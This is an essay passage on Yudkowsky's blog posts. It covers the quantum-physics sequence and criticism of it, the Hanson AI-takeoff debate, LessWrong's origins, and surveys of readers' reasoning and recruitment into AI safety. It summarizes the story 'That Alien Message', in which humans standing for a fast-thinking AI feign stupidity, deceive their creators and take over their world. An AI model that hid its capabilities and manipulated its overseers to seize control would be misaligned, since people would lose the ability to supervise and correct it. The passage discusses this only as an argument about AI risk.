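The squared lengths give the relative frequencies of the outcomes. The two contributions to Detector 1 cancel, so it never fires. If someone blocks the path between B and D, only the contributions through C remain. These are −i and 1, which have the same length, so the detectors fire equally often. Blocking a path has therefore made photons arrive at Detector 1, where none arrived before. This could not happen with balls that bounced off half-silvered mirrors at random, since half of them would reach Detector 1 when both paths were open.

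The post leaves out a factor of 1/√2 at each half-silvered mirror, so its numbers give only ratios. *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004), a popular book that describes the same apparatus, says that each of these mirrors sends half of the light's energy each way, so each should also divide the amplitude by √2. Light meets two of them on the way to a detector, so every amplitude in the table should be half as large. Detector 2 then has an amplitude of 1 and fires every time. With the path blocked, each detector fires on a quarter of the runs, and the photon hits the block on the other half. *Amplitudes*, a textbook chapter on a similar experiment with atoms, gives the same pattern. At the output where the paths cancel, the probability is 1/4 with either path open alone and 0 with both open.

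*Distinct Configurations* adds a sensor between A and C that changes state when a photon passes. Amplitudes cancel only if they belong to exactly the same arrangement of every particle. The i and −i at Detector 1 now belong to different arrangements, one with the sensor triggered and one without, so they no longer cancel. The four combinations of detector and sensor state each have a probability of 1/4, so both detectors fire equally often.

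Some early physicists took results like this to mean that conscious observation changes what happens. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody has to read the sensor. The result is the same if the passing photon moves one particle far enough, or if the sensor sends a signal into empty space where no one will receive it. He regarded the belief that consciousness plays a special role as another case of the mind projection fallacy.

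### Decoherence and many worlds

Physicists call this loss of cancellation decoherence. A detector contains an enormous number of particles. Once their positions depend on which way a photon went, the two parts of the wavefunction (the whole collection of amplitudes) have practically no chance of canceling or reinforcing each other again. The same equations, applied to a physicist who reads the detector, give a sum of two parts, one in which the photon went left and the physicist sees "LEFT", and one in which it went right and the physicist sees "RIGHT".

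People only ever see one result, so the traditional theory adds a rule, called collapse, that removes all parts but one when someone makes a measurement. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping this rule. Under his proposal, now called the many-worlds interpretation, every part continues to exist, with its own copy of the person who made the measurement. This suited Yudkowsky's view of probability, because if every outcome happens, nothing in the world itself is random.

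Yudkowsky defended many-worlds against the objection that it implies an extravagant number of unseen worlds. He argued that a theory's simplicity depends on how many laws it needs, not on how many things those laws imply. He suggested writing each theory as a computer program and counting the lines. A collapse theory needs all the code for many-worlds, plus more code to delete the other branches. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence, makes this measure of simplicity exact by giving a program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

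He had prepared for this with the example of a spaceship that travels so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from it from ever reaching us again. We should still believe that it exists, since we would need an extra law to make it vanish. Collapse would also be a very odd law. According to Yudkowsky, it would be the only one in physics that acts faster than light, and physicists have never said exactly when it applies.

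### Reasoning ahead of experiment

*The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?* (May 2008) opens with a question from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind: "You are writing a lot about physics recently. Why?" Yudkowsky answered that he wanted a clear case in which the rules of science and the rules of probability disagree. People can argue endlessly about which hypothesis is simplest in medicine or economics, but he thought they could settle the question in physics.

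By the traditional rules, a new theory has to predict something the old one does not and then pass the test. Many-worlds and collapse seem to predict the same results, so a physicist who follows these rules keeps the older theory. For a Bayesian, the comparison looks like this, with M for many-worlds, C for collapse and E for the experimental results:

P(M|E) / P(C|E) = [P(E|M) / P(E|C)] × [P(M) / P(C)]

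If both theories predict the results equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the answer depends on the priors. Yudkowsky thought simplicity weighted the priors heavily toward many-worlds. He told readers they had to choose between "rejecting the scientific method, or embracing insanity".

Yudkowsky didn't want scientists to stop doing experiments. Science began requiring them because people who relied on thought alone kept fooling themselves, and without that requirement anyone could add angels to a theory and call it more elegant. He gave the example of Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a famous theorem about Bayesian reasoners. Aumann was also an Orthodox Jew who had helped test whether the Torah contained hidden prophecies, and he concluded that the tests had failed to confirm them. Yudkowsky doubted that such a person would be better off trusting Solomonoff induction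 over experiment.

Yudkowsky's advice was for individuals. Science lets people believe any idea that experiments haven't refuted, whereas he thought the evidence someone has at a given moment supports one exact degree of confidence. He also argued that science depends on people who can reason ahead of the experiments, since someone has to choose which of countless hypotheses to test. His main example was Albert Einstein, who was confident in general relativity before it was publicly confirmed.

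One commenter, evidently Legg since he referred to "my question", was only partly satisfied. He wrote that the connection to the safety of artificial general intelligence "isn't yet obvious to me".

*That Alien Message*, published on May 22, makes that connection clearer. In this story, people with an average IQ of 140 notice stars brightening and dimming, one per second, in what looks like a binary code. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture, and the next picture starts ten years later. By the third, they have worked out much of the physics of a universe with five dimensions of space. The senders are slow, rather stupid creatures who run our universe as a simulation and are trying to teach us the word "rock". Humanity pretends to be stupid too, gains access to the aliens' internet, and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines, all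 without raising suspicion. From the start of two-way communication, the takeover lasts three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans.

The humans are in the position of an AI that thinks much faster than its makers. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. A new bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so thirty perfectly chosen bits could single out one hypothesis among a billion. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

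The blogger titotal later disputed this passage at length. Three frames are enough to estimate the apple's acceleration, but Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same fall to within about one part in a billion, a difference far too small for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky himself grants that a bit carries no information about things it does not correlate with. A very fast mind might still invent general relativity as a mathematical possibility, which is all he claimed, but it would need other data to find out whether the theory was true. Even in the story, the humans learn a good deal from the aliens' physics experiments.

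### Objections to the quantum series

Yudkowsky admitted that many-worlds did not explain the Born rule, which says that an outcome's probability is its squared amplitude. Physicists need the rule to make predictions. If an experiment with outcome probabilities of 90% and 10% simply produced two worlds that counted equally, the experimenter should expect each result half the time. In his guide to the series, Yudkowsky described why the rule holds as an open problem and the last serious mystery in quantum physics.

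Hanson had proposed a solution in which larger worlds disrupt very small ones, so that counting the surviving worlds gives the right frequencies. Mitchell Porter, a frequent critic who commented on *Why Quantum*, objected that the proposal relied on a vague definition of a world. The philosopher David Wallace later developed an argument by the physicist David Deutsch that derives the Born rule from principles of rational choice, but other researchers dispute the derivation.

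The gap weakens the argument from simplicity. Solomonoff induction compares programs by how well they predict what an observer sees. A program that computes every world still needs instructions for picking out one observer's experiences with the right frequencies, and these instructions serve the same purpose as the Born rule. If they have to be added, many-worlds is no longer just the collapse theory with a rule removed. Commenters also pointed out that a program's length depends on the programming language, and no one knows which language is the right one for describing the universe.

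Porter also complained that Yudkowsky ignored most of the alternatives. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and the wavefunction guides them, so there is only one set of visible results. Other theories treat collapse as a random physical process that happens all the time, whether or not anyone makes a measurement. The charge that collapse is never precisely defined doesn't apply to these theories. Some of Yudkowsky's other arguments do apply to Bohmian mechanics, which needs an extra law and lets distant particles affect each other instantly. But readers of the series would hardly know that any of these theories existed. In *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, Porter wrote that the main error was to call many-worlds obviously correct, whether or not it is correct.

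Porter's complaint that many-worlds has no version compatible with relativity is weaker. As another commenter replied, many-worlds uses the standard equations without collapse, and physicists already have relativistic versions of those equations.

Another commenter said the most radical Bayesians they knew of were the physicists Caves, Fuchs and Schack, who all reject many-worlds and take the wavefunction to describe an observer's beliefs. So people can fully accept Bayesian reasoning without reaching Yudkowsky's conclusion, which makes the choice between "Science" and "Bayes" look artificial.

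The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010) objected to that choice too, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*. He argued that Bayes's theorem cannot decide between two interpretations when no data favor either, and that simplicity and beauty have often led physicists to the wrong theory. He had read only three of the posts, and not the earlier ones in which Yudkowsky argued for simplicity. One of Pigliucci's readers replied that anyone can invent five theories that fit the same data as an accepted one, so scientists need something besides data to choose between them. This is a good answer to Pigliucci, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's position, because it means that scientists have relied on simplicity all along. A commenter on *The Dilemma* gave the example of Copernicus, whose theory at first explained the data no better than the old one but attracted people because it was simple.

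Supporters of many-worlds like such comparisons. Scott Alexander's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* defends Yudkowsky's confidence by quoting Deutsch, who compared physicists who resist many-worlds to a Galileo who refused to believe that the Earth goes around the Sun. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the analogy in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012). A main physics question in the discussion that followed was whether decoherence caused by gravity can be reversed. If someone could undo a measurement completely, its two branches could cancel like the paths in the mirror experiment, which would be strong evidence that both had been real. If nature makes this impossible, the other worlds may remain untestable.

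Physicists remain divided. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 researchers, 36% favored the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional family of views that includes collapse, and 15% favored many-worlds. Only 24% thought their preferred interpretation was correct; the rest considered it adequate or useful. The survey can't settle which interpretation is right, but its results are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that the argument should have ended fifty years before he wrote. He allowed that new evidence could reopen it, though he saw no reason to expect any.

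Readers also disagreed about his physics. One called most of the series wrong, while another said people with graduate training had checked it over the years and found no significant errors. The later posts on physics without time drew particular criticism, though Yudkowsky had labeled them speculative. A third reader thought he explained the established science well and the problems began when he argued for many-worlds.

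Yudkowsky defended his choice of subject in *Why Quantum?*, published on June 4. Many-worlds was almost the only case he knew in which science and Bayesian reasoning directly conflicted, and he thought people who had seen one such conflict would be less likely to confuse the two. But readers who doubt the example have no reason to accept the lesson, and most of them cannot check the physics. One LessWrong commenter argued that the lesson didn't need quantum physics, since people in a simulated world without it could still reason well.

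Another commenter took *Why Quantum?* to mean that readers whom Yudkowsky had persuaded about physics should need less argument to accept his other unusual claims. The commenter asked about "adverse selection", since a writer can choose to argue in detail for his best-supported claims and ask for trust on the rest.

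## What the posts led to, from late 2008 to 2026

After the quantum series, Yudkowsky wrote about human values and then about AI. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (August 2008), he imagined creatures who care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the right size. A human reader can see that the right sizes are prime numbers, but the creatures have never worked this out and fight wars over particular heaps. Some of them want to build a superintelligent machine and see no danger in it, because they assume anything so intelligent would make correct heaps. Yudkowsky thought people make the same mistake when they expect a superintelligence to become kind, because it could learn exactly what humans value without wanting any of it.

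The story applies the mind projection fallacy to morality, because its creatures think any clever mind would see the rightness in a heap. Yudkowsky also drew on the point in his evolution posts that human wants do not reduce to one principle. That winter he wrote a series called Fun Theory about what would make a future worth living in. One of its arguments, according to LessWrong's *Less Wrong 2009 Articles Summaries*, is that people may be better off in a world with better rules, which they can understand and use to run their own lives, than in one with a deity who answers prayers.

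In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog about how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky expected that once an AI could redesign itself, it would use each improvement to find the next. It might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, and the first project to get there could then decide the future alone. Hanson expected many groups to make small advances and to copy or buy them from each other. He thought growth might become extremely fast by today's standards, but that no single machine would get far ahead of all the others.

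Much of the dispute was about method. Hanson wanted to use ideas that economists had already tested on past growth, and he distrusted concepts invented for an event nobody had seen. Yudkowsky thought the event would be too unlike the past for those ideas to apply. He relied on his posts from the spring, which argued that people can reason ahead of experiment and that a mind much faster than its makers could do a great deal before they noticed. Neither man persuaded the other. Their continued disagreement was a little awkward for the blog, because Aumann's theorem says that ideal Bayesians who start from the same priors and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing.

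### LessWrong and the 2015 book

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, quotes LessWrong's description of itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, also read LessWrong.

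The Singularity Institute found some of its staff among these readers. Muehlhauser wrote for LessWrong before he became the institute's director. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who succeeded him in 2015, had also come to the institute's work through the site. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes Benton House, an early shared home meant to recruit talented young rationalists. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and got himself out of bed in the mornings by thinking that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He became a programmer and now donates to AI safety and global health charities.

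In 2010 Yudkowsky also began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction in which Harry is trained in science. It reached many people who would never have started reading the several hundred essays in the Sequences.

The institute published *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* in March 2015. It is an electronic book of more than three hundred of the posts, which Bensinger put into a new order and in places rewrote. In Yudkowsky's *Preface* (2015), he lists five large mistakes:

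1. He had not realized that the hard part of learning to think this way was working out how to practice it, and had taught theory instead.
2. He had written to help people solve big, important problems, and chose impressive, abstract examples when he should have helped them with everyday life.
3. He had paid too much attention to rational belief and too little to rational action.
4. He had organized the material badly, and should have set up a wiki much earlier.
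5. He had spoken with open contempt about ideas he considered stupid.

The first two are connected, because people learn a skill by practicing it, and it is hard to practice on the fate of civilization or the interpretation of quantum mechanics. It is odd that he missed this, because his first post for Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, was called "The Martial Art of Rationality". LessWrong's *Less Wrong/Article summaries* gives its message as "Rationality is a technique to be trained." By 2015 he was leaving it to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in four-day workshops, to fix the problem.

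He was less sorry about the contempt. He still thought that ridicule sometimes wakes people up, and that people who hear only courteous replies to homeopathy may conclude that they can believe in it without any penalty. But he had come to worry about communities that normally mock unpopular outside views. One commenter had been unable to recommend the posts to Christian friends because the posts were hostile to religion.

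All five mistakes concerned what he chose to teach and how he taught it. He did not withdraw any of the claims about physics or psychology that critics had disputed by then. Overall, he judged that the posts had helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably, and were "better than nothing".

### Whether readers reason better

Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, doubted the practical benefits of the posts a month after the site opened. His *Extreme Rationality* (2009) is about what the posts add to the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He had gained a great deal of clarity from them, but could not think of any practical benefit apart from an interest in evolutionary psychology. Another member had asked readers to list the benefits they had gained, but only a handful replied, and most of their answers weren't very practical. This is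 fairly telling, because such a request should attract the people who benefited most, along with some who only think they did.

Alexander offered several explanations. A lack of willpower may be the main limit for most people, since better decisions don't help unless they carry them out. Most people already think carefully enough about their own business, even if they talk nonsense about politics. A lot of skill isn't explicit reasoning, which is why studying calculus won't make anyone good at pool. He guessed that the correlation between this kind of training and success was "closer to 0.1 than to 1". A correlation of 0.1 would account for about 1% of the variation in success.

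He also tried counting his own decisions for a few days. He made fewer conscious decisions than he expected, almost never used the special techniques, and didn't consistently follow the conclusions when he did. A commenter answered that people make plenty of avoidable mistakes, such as training for years for a job without looking up what it pays. That is true, but people can avoid that mistake without knowing Bayes's theorem.

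The first real data came from LessWrong's 2012 reader survey, to which CFAR added five questions based on psychology experiments. About 1,100 people answered at least one of them. The analysis scored respondents' involvement with the site based on how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been around, how they used the site, how many votes their writing had received and whether they went to meetups. The table shows the share who chose the answer that suggests less bias.

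| Question | Earlier study | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Which hospital has more days with over 60% girls? | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| $55 today or $75 in 60 days? | about half | 90% | 93% |
| Which migraine drug to prescribe? | not available | 44% | 57% |

In the first question, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, but we aren't told whether Anne is. The answer is yes either way, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell. In the second question, one hospital has 45 births a day and the other has 15. Small samples vary more, so the small hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25.

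The drug question has no correct answer. It included a third drug that was plainly worse than one of the other two, which tends to make that one look better than it is. The survey had no comparison group that chose between only the first two drugs, so the result is hard to interpret.

The fifth question tested anchoring. Respondents took a random three-digit number and then guessed the height of the tallest redwood in feet. Among Americans, each extra 100 in the random number raised the guess by about 14 feet. The effect was 55 feet in the original redwood study and equivalent to 36 feet in a well-known study that used a wheel of fortune. Participants in the original redwood study, though, had less reason to think the number was random. The anchor affected involved readers as much as newcomers.

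Intelligence explains only a little of this. On the question about Anne, adjusting for test scores reduced the gap between the most and least involved readers from 27 percentage points to 24. Self-selection is a bigger problem. People who already enjoy such puzzles are more likely to stay on a site about them and to finish several hundred essays. Readers had also seen many similar questions before, and everyone on the site was expecting a trick. One commenter knew members who would do very well on this test but constantly fooled themselves in their own lives.

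CFAR later studied its own workshops. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared participants' survey answers from shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. They were somewhat happier and more conscientious, more satisfied with their work (by 0.36 standard deviations), and more likely to say they planned their projects well (by 0.45 standard deviations). Their incomes and working hours had not changed.

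The results on bias were much weaker. Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw the same question twice. On the question about Anne, 34% were right before and 43% after, a difference that chance could easily produce. For three other biases, the study found no detectable bias in the group before the workshop, so it couldn't show an improvement.

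The study had no control group, and participants had chosen to come, perhaps when they were ready to change something. People who didn't benefit from the workshop may also have ignored the second survey. Keys checked for this by following up with nonrespondents from two workshops until 88% had answered, and the average gain stayed the same. Even if the workshops caused all the gains, that wouldn't show that reading the posts helps, because the workshops ran in person for four days and taught practical exercises, which Yudkowsky said the posts had failed to do. The only evidence that reading the posts improves anyone's reasoning is therefore the 2012 survey, which can't separate the effect of training from self-selection.

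### Whether the posts brought people into AI safety

The evidence on recruitment is better. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist work, surveyed 217 people, most of them doing or considering longtermist work, which is work for the sake of the far future, such as preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists Yudkowsky's writing among the seven influences that did well on every measure of influence the survey used. The others included Bostrom's writing, the philosopher Peter Singer's, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Respondents rated LessWrong separately, and it came slightly lower.

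Among other measures of influence, Open Philanthropy asked respondents to name the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. Respondents then rated 34 organizations, works and meeting places from "hindered a lot" (−10 points) to "helped a lot" (+10). Yudkowsky's writing scored higher than some organizations, although no single influence received as much as 10% of the points. The answers weren't very stable. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one of the 34 influences when asked openly, then preferred a different one when they saw the list.

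Open Philanthropy invited people its staff and advisers knew and thought promising, so the survey consists mostly of success stories. It shows that many people in the field credit Yudkowsky, but not what fraction of his readers entered it, which must be small given how many people read the posts. Open Philanthropy also counted the Sequences together with his other writing. It found that its respondents were somewhat more likely than effective altruists in general to have first come across these ideas through LessWrong or the Harry Potter story.

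The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *interpersonal approaches for x risk education*, recalled finding the Harry Potter story by chance and then reading the Sequences, by which point he thought making AI safe was a serious problem. He decided it was "basically The Problem" only after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He was in the second year of a doctorate and wondered if he was too late to start. Nobody can say whether Bostrom's book would have been enough without the posts.

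Not all the recruits ended up agreeing with Yudkowsky. OpenAI scored well in the same survey because its employees tended to say that working there had increased the good they could do, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that companies building AI systems like OpenAI's are endangering everyone.

### Warnings about cults

Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with groups around it, several of which had gone badly wrong. At one, Leverage Research, some teams spent so long analyzing each other's minds that they came to believe in demons. Another was the Zizians, a small group that Brennan links to six violent deaths.

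Brennan puts some of the blame on the Sequences, which in Brennan's view implicitly promise that people who learn the art of thinking can solve all their problems and join a small elite that will shape humanity's future. Brennan considers this promise false and most appealing to people whose lives are going badly. Several interviewees said the posts supply the raw material for a cult. If the whole future is at stake, an argument about who washed the dishes can seem momentous, and almost any sacrifice can seem justified. Readers who have learned to distrust ordinary experts may also distrust themselves and look for someone who seems to know better.

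Yudkowsky had anticipated much of this. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (December 2007), he argued that groups drift toward cultishness as naturally as hot and cold objects reach the same temperature, so their members have to keep working against it. A good cause doesn't protect them, even if that cause is rationality. He cited Ayn Rand's followers, who praised independent thought but ended up treating her judgment as final. In October 2008 he added that human brains evolved to find noble reasons for seizing power, so people should keep some ethical rules, which he called ethical injunctions, even when they have a convincing argument for breaking them.

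In 2025, Brennan advised the community to talk about ethical injunctions, among other things. The posts had included this warning for seventeen years, but some of the people who most needed it had not absorbed it. This looks like the first mistake Yudkowsky describes in his preface, since his readers knew the theory of how groups go wrong but had little practice in noticing it in their own groups.

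Brennan also defends the community, arguing that most of it works well and that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult, keeps company with people who disagree with him, and discourages isolation. Groups with a practical goal mostly stayed healthy, even inside Leverage, while the trouble came in groups that spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's psychology. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Ten interviews, mostly about groups already known to have failed, can't settle that. They are better evidence of how people in these groups came to act as they did. Most interviewees insisted that the groups' beliefs were the main cause of that behavior, not an excuse added later.

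### Whether people needed the training

Yudkowsky started from the idea that people had to learn to reason better before they could think properly about AI. In 2025 some early members of the community discussed that idea with Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter writing a book about them, and Zack Davis (2025) published the exchange. Davis, a longtime reader, thought most educated people hear about superintelligence and immediately compare it to religion, as Davis had done in a diary entry at seventeen. Davis suspected that this reaction is why Yudkowsky "had to 'back up'" and write the Sequences instead of just working on his institute.

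Davis gave Metz himself as an example. Metz had said in a 2021 podcast that since nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". Davis answered that not knowing the future is a fact about us, and that people can still state probabilities and check them against what happens. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of sun on each of ten days should see about seven sunny ones. Metz replied that Davis had explained the position well but that other positions deserved to be heard too.

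Michael Vassar, who ran the Singularity Institute after 2008, had a different view of the public. In October 2025 he told Metz that he and Yudkowsky had found cab drivers and people in shops more reasonable about AI than educated people were. The former had a strong intuition that humanity shouldn't make itself extinct, whereas members of the elite tended to wonder whether extinction was just part of the cycle of life. Davis and Vassar agree that educated people, who were most of Yudkowsky's audience in 2007, react badly. But if Vassar is right about everyone else, they could follow the basic argument without hundreds of essays on how to think. His evidence is conversations he remembers, though, and it is much easier to find extinction undesirable than to judge how likely AI is to cause it.

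According to Vassar, those conversations were the reason for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares make their case to general readers who may never have heard of Bayes's theorem. Yudkowsky was trying the direct approach again, sixteen years after writing that it had failed. Readers in 2025 had already talked to chatbots, so even a great success would not show that the direct approach would have worked in 2007. Vassar was also wary of reading too much into Yudkowsky's fame, which he thought had grown faster than Yudkowsky's record of correct predictions.

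Even if the book persuades many readers to worry about AI, their concern isn't evidence that they reason clearly. Someone who worries because of a film, a lost job or a dislike of technology companies would worry whether or not the danger was real. Yudkowsky had also wanted people who could do the research, and public concern isn't evidence that the posts made anyone better at it.
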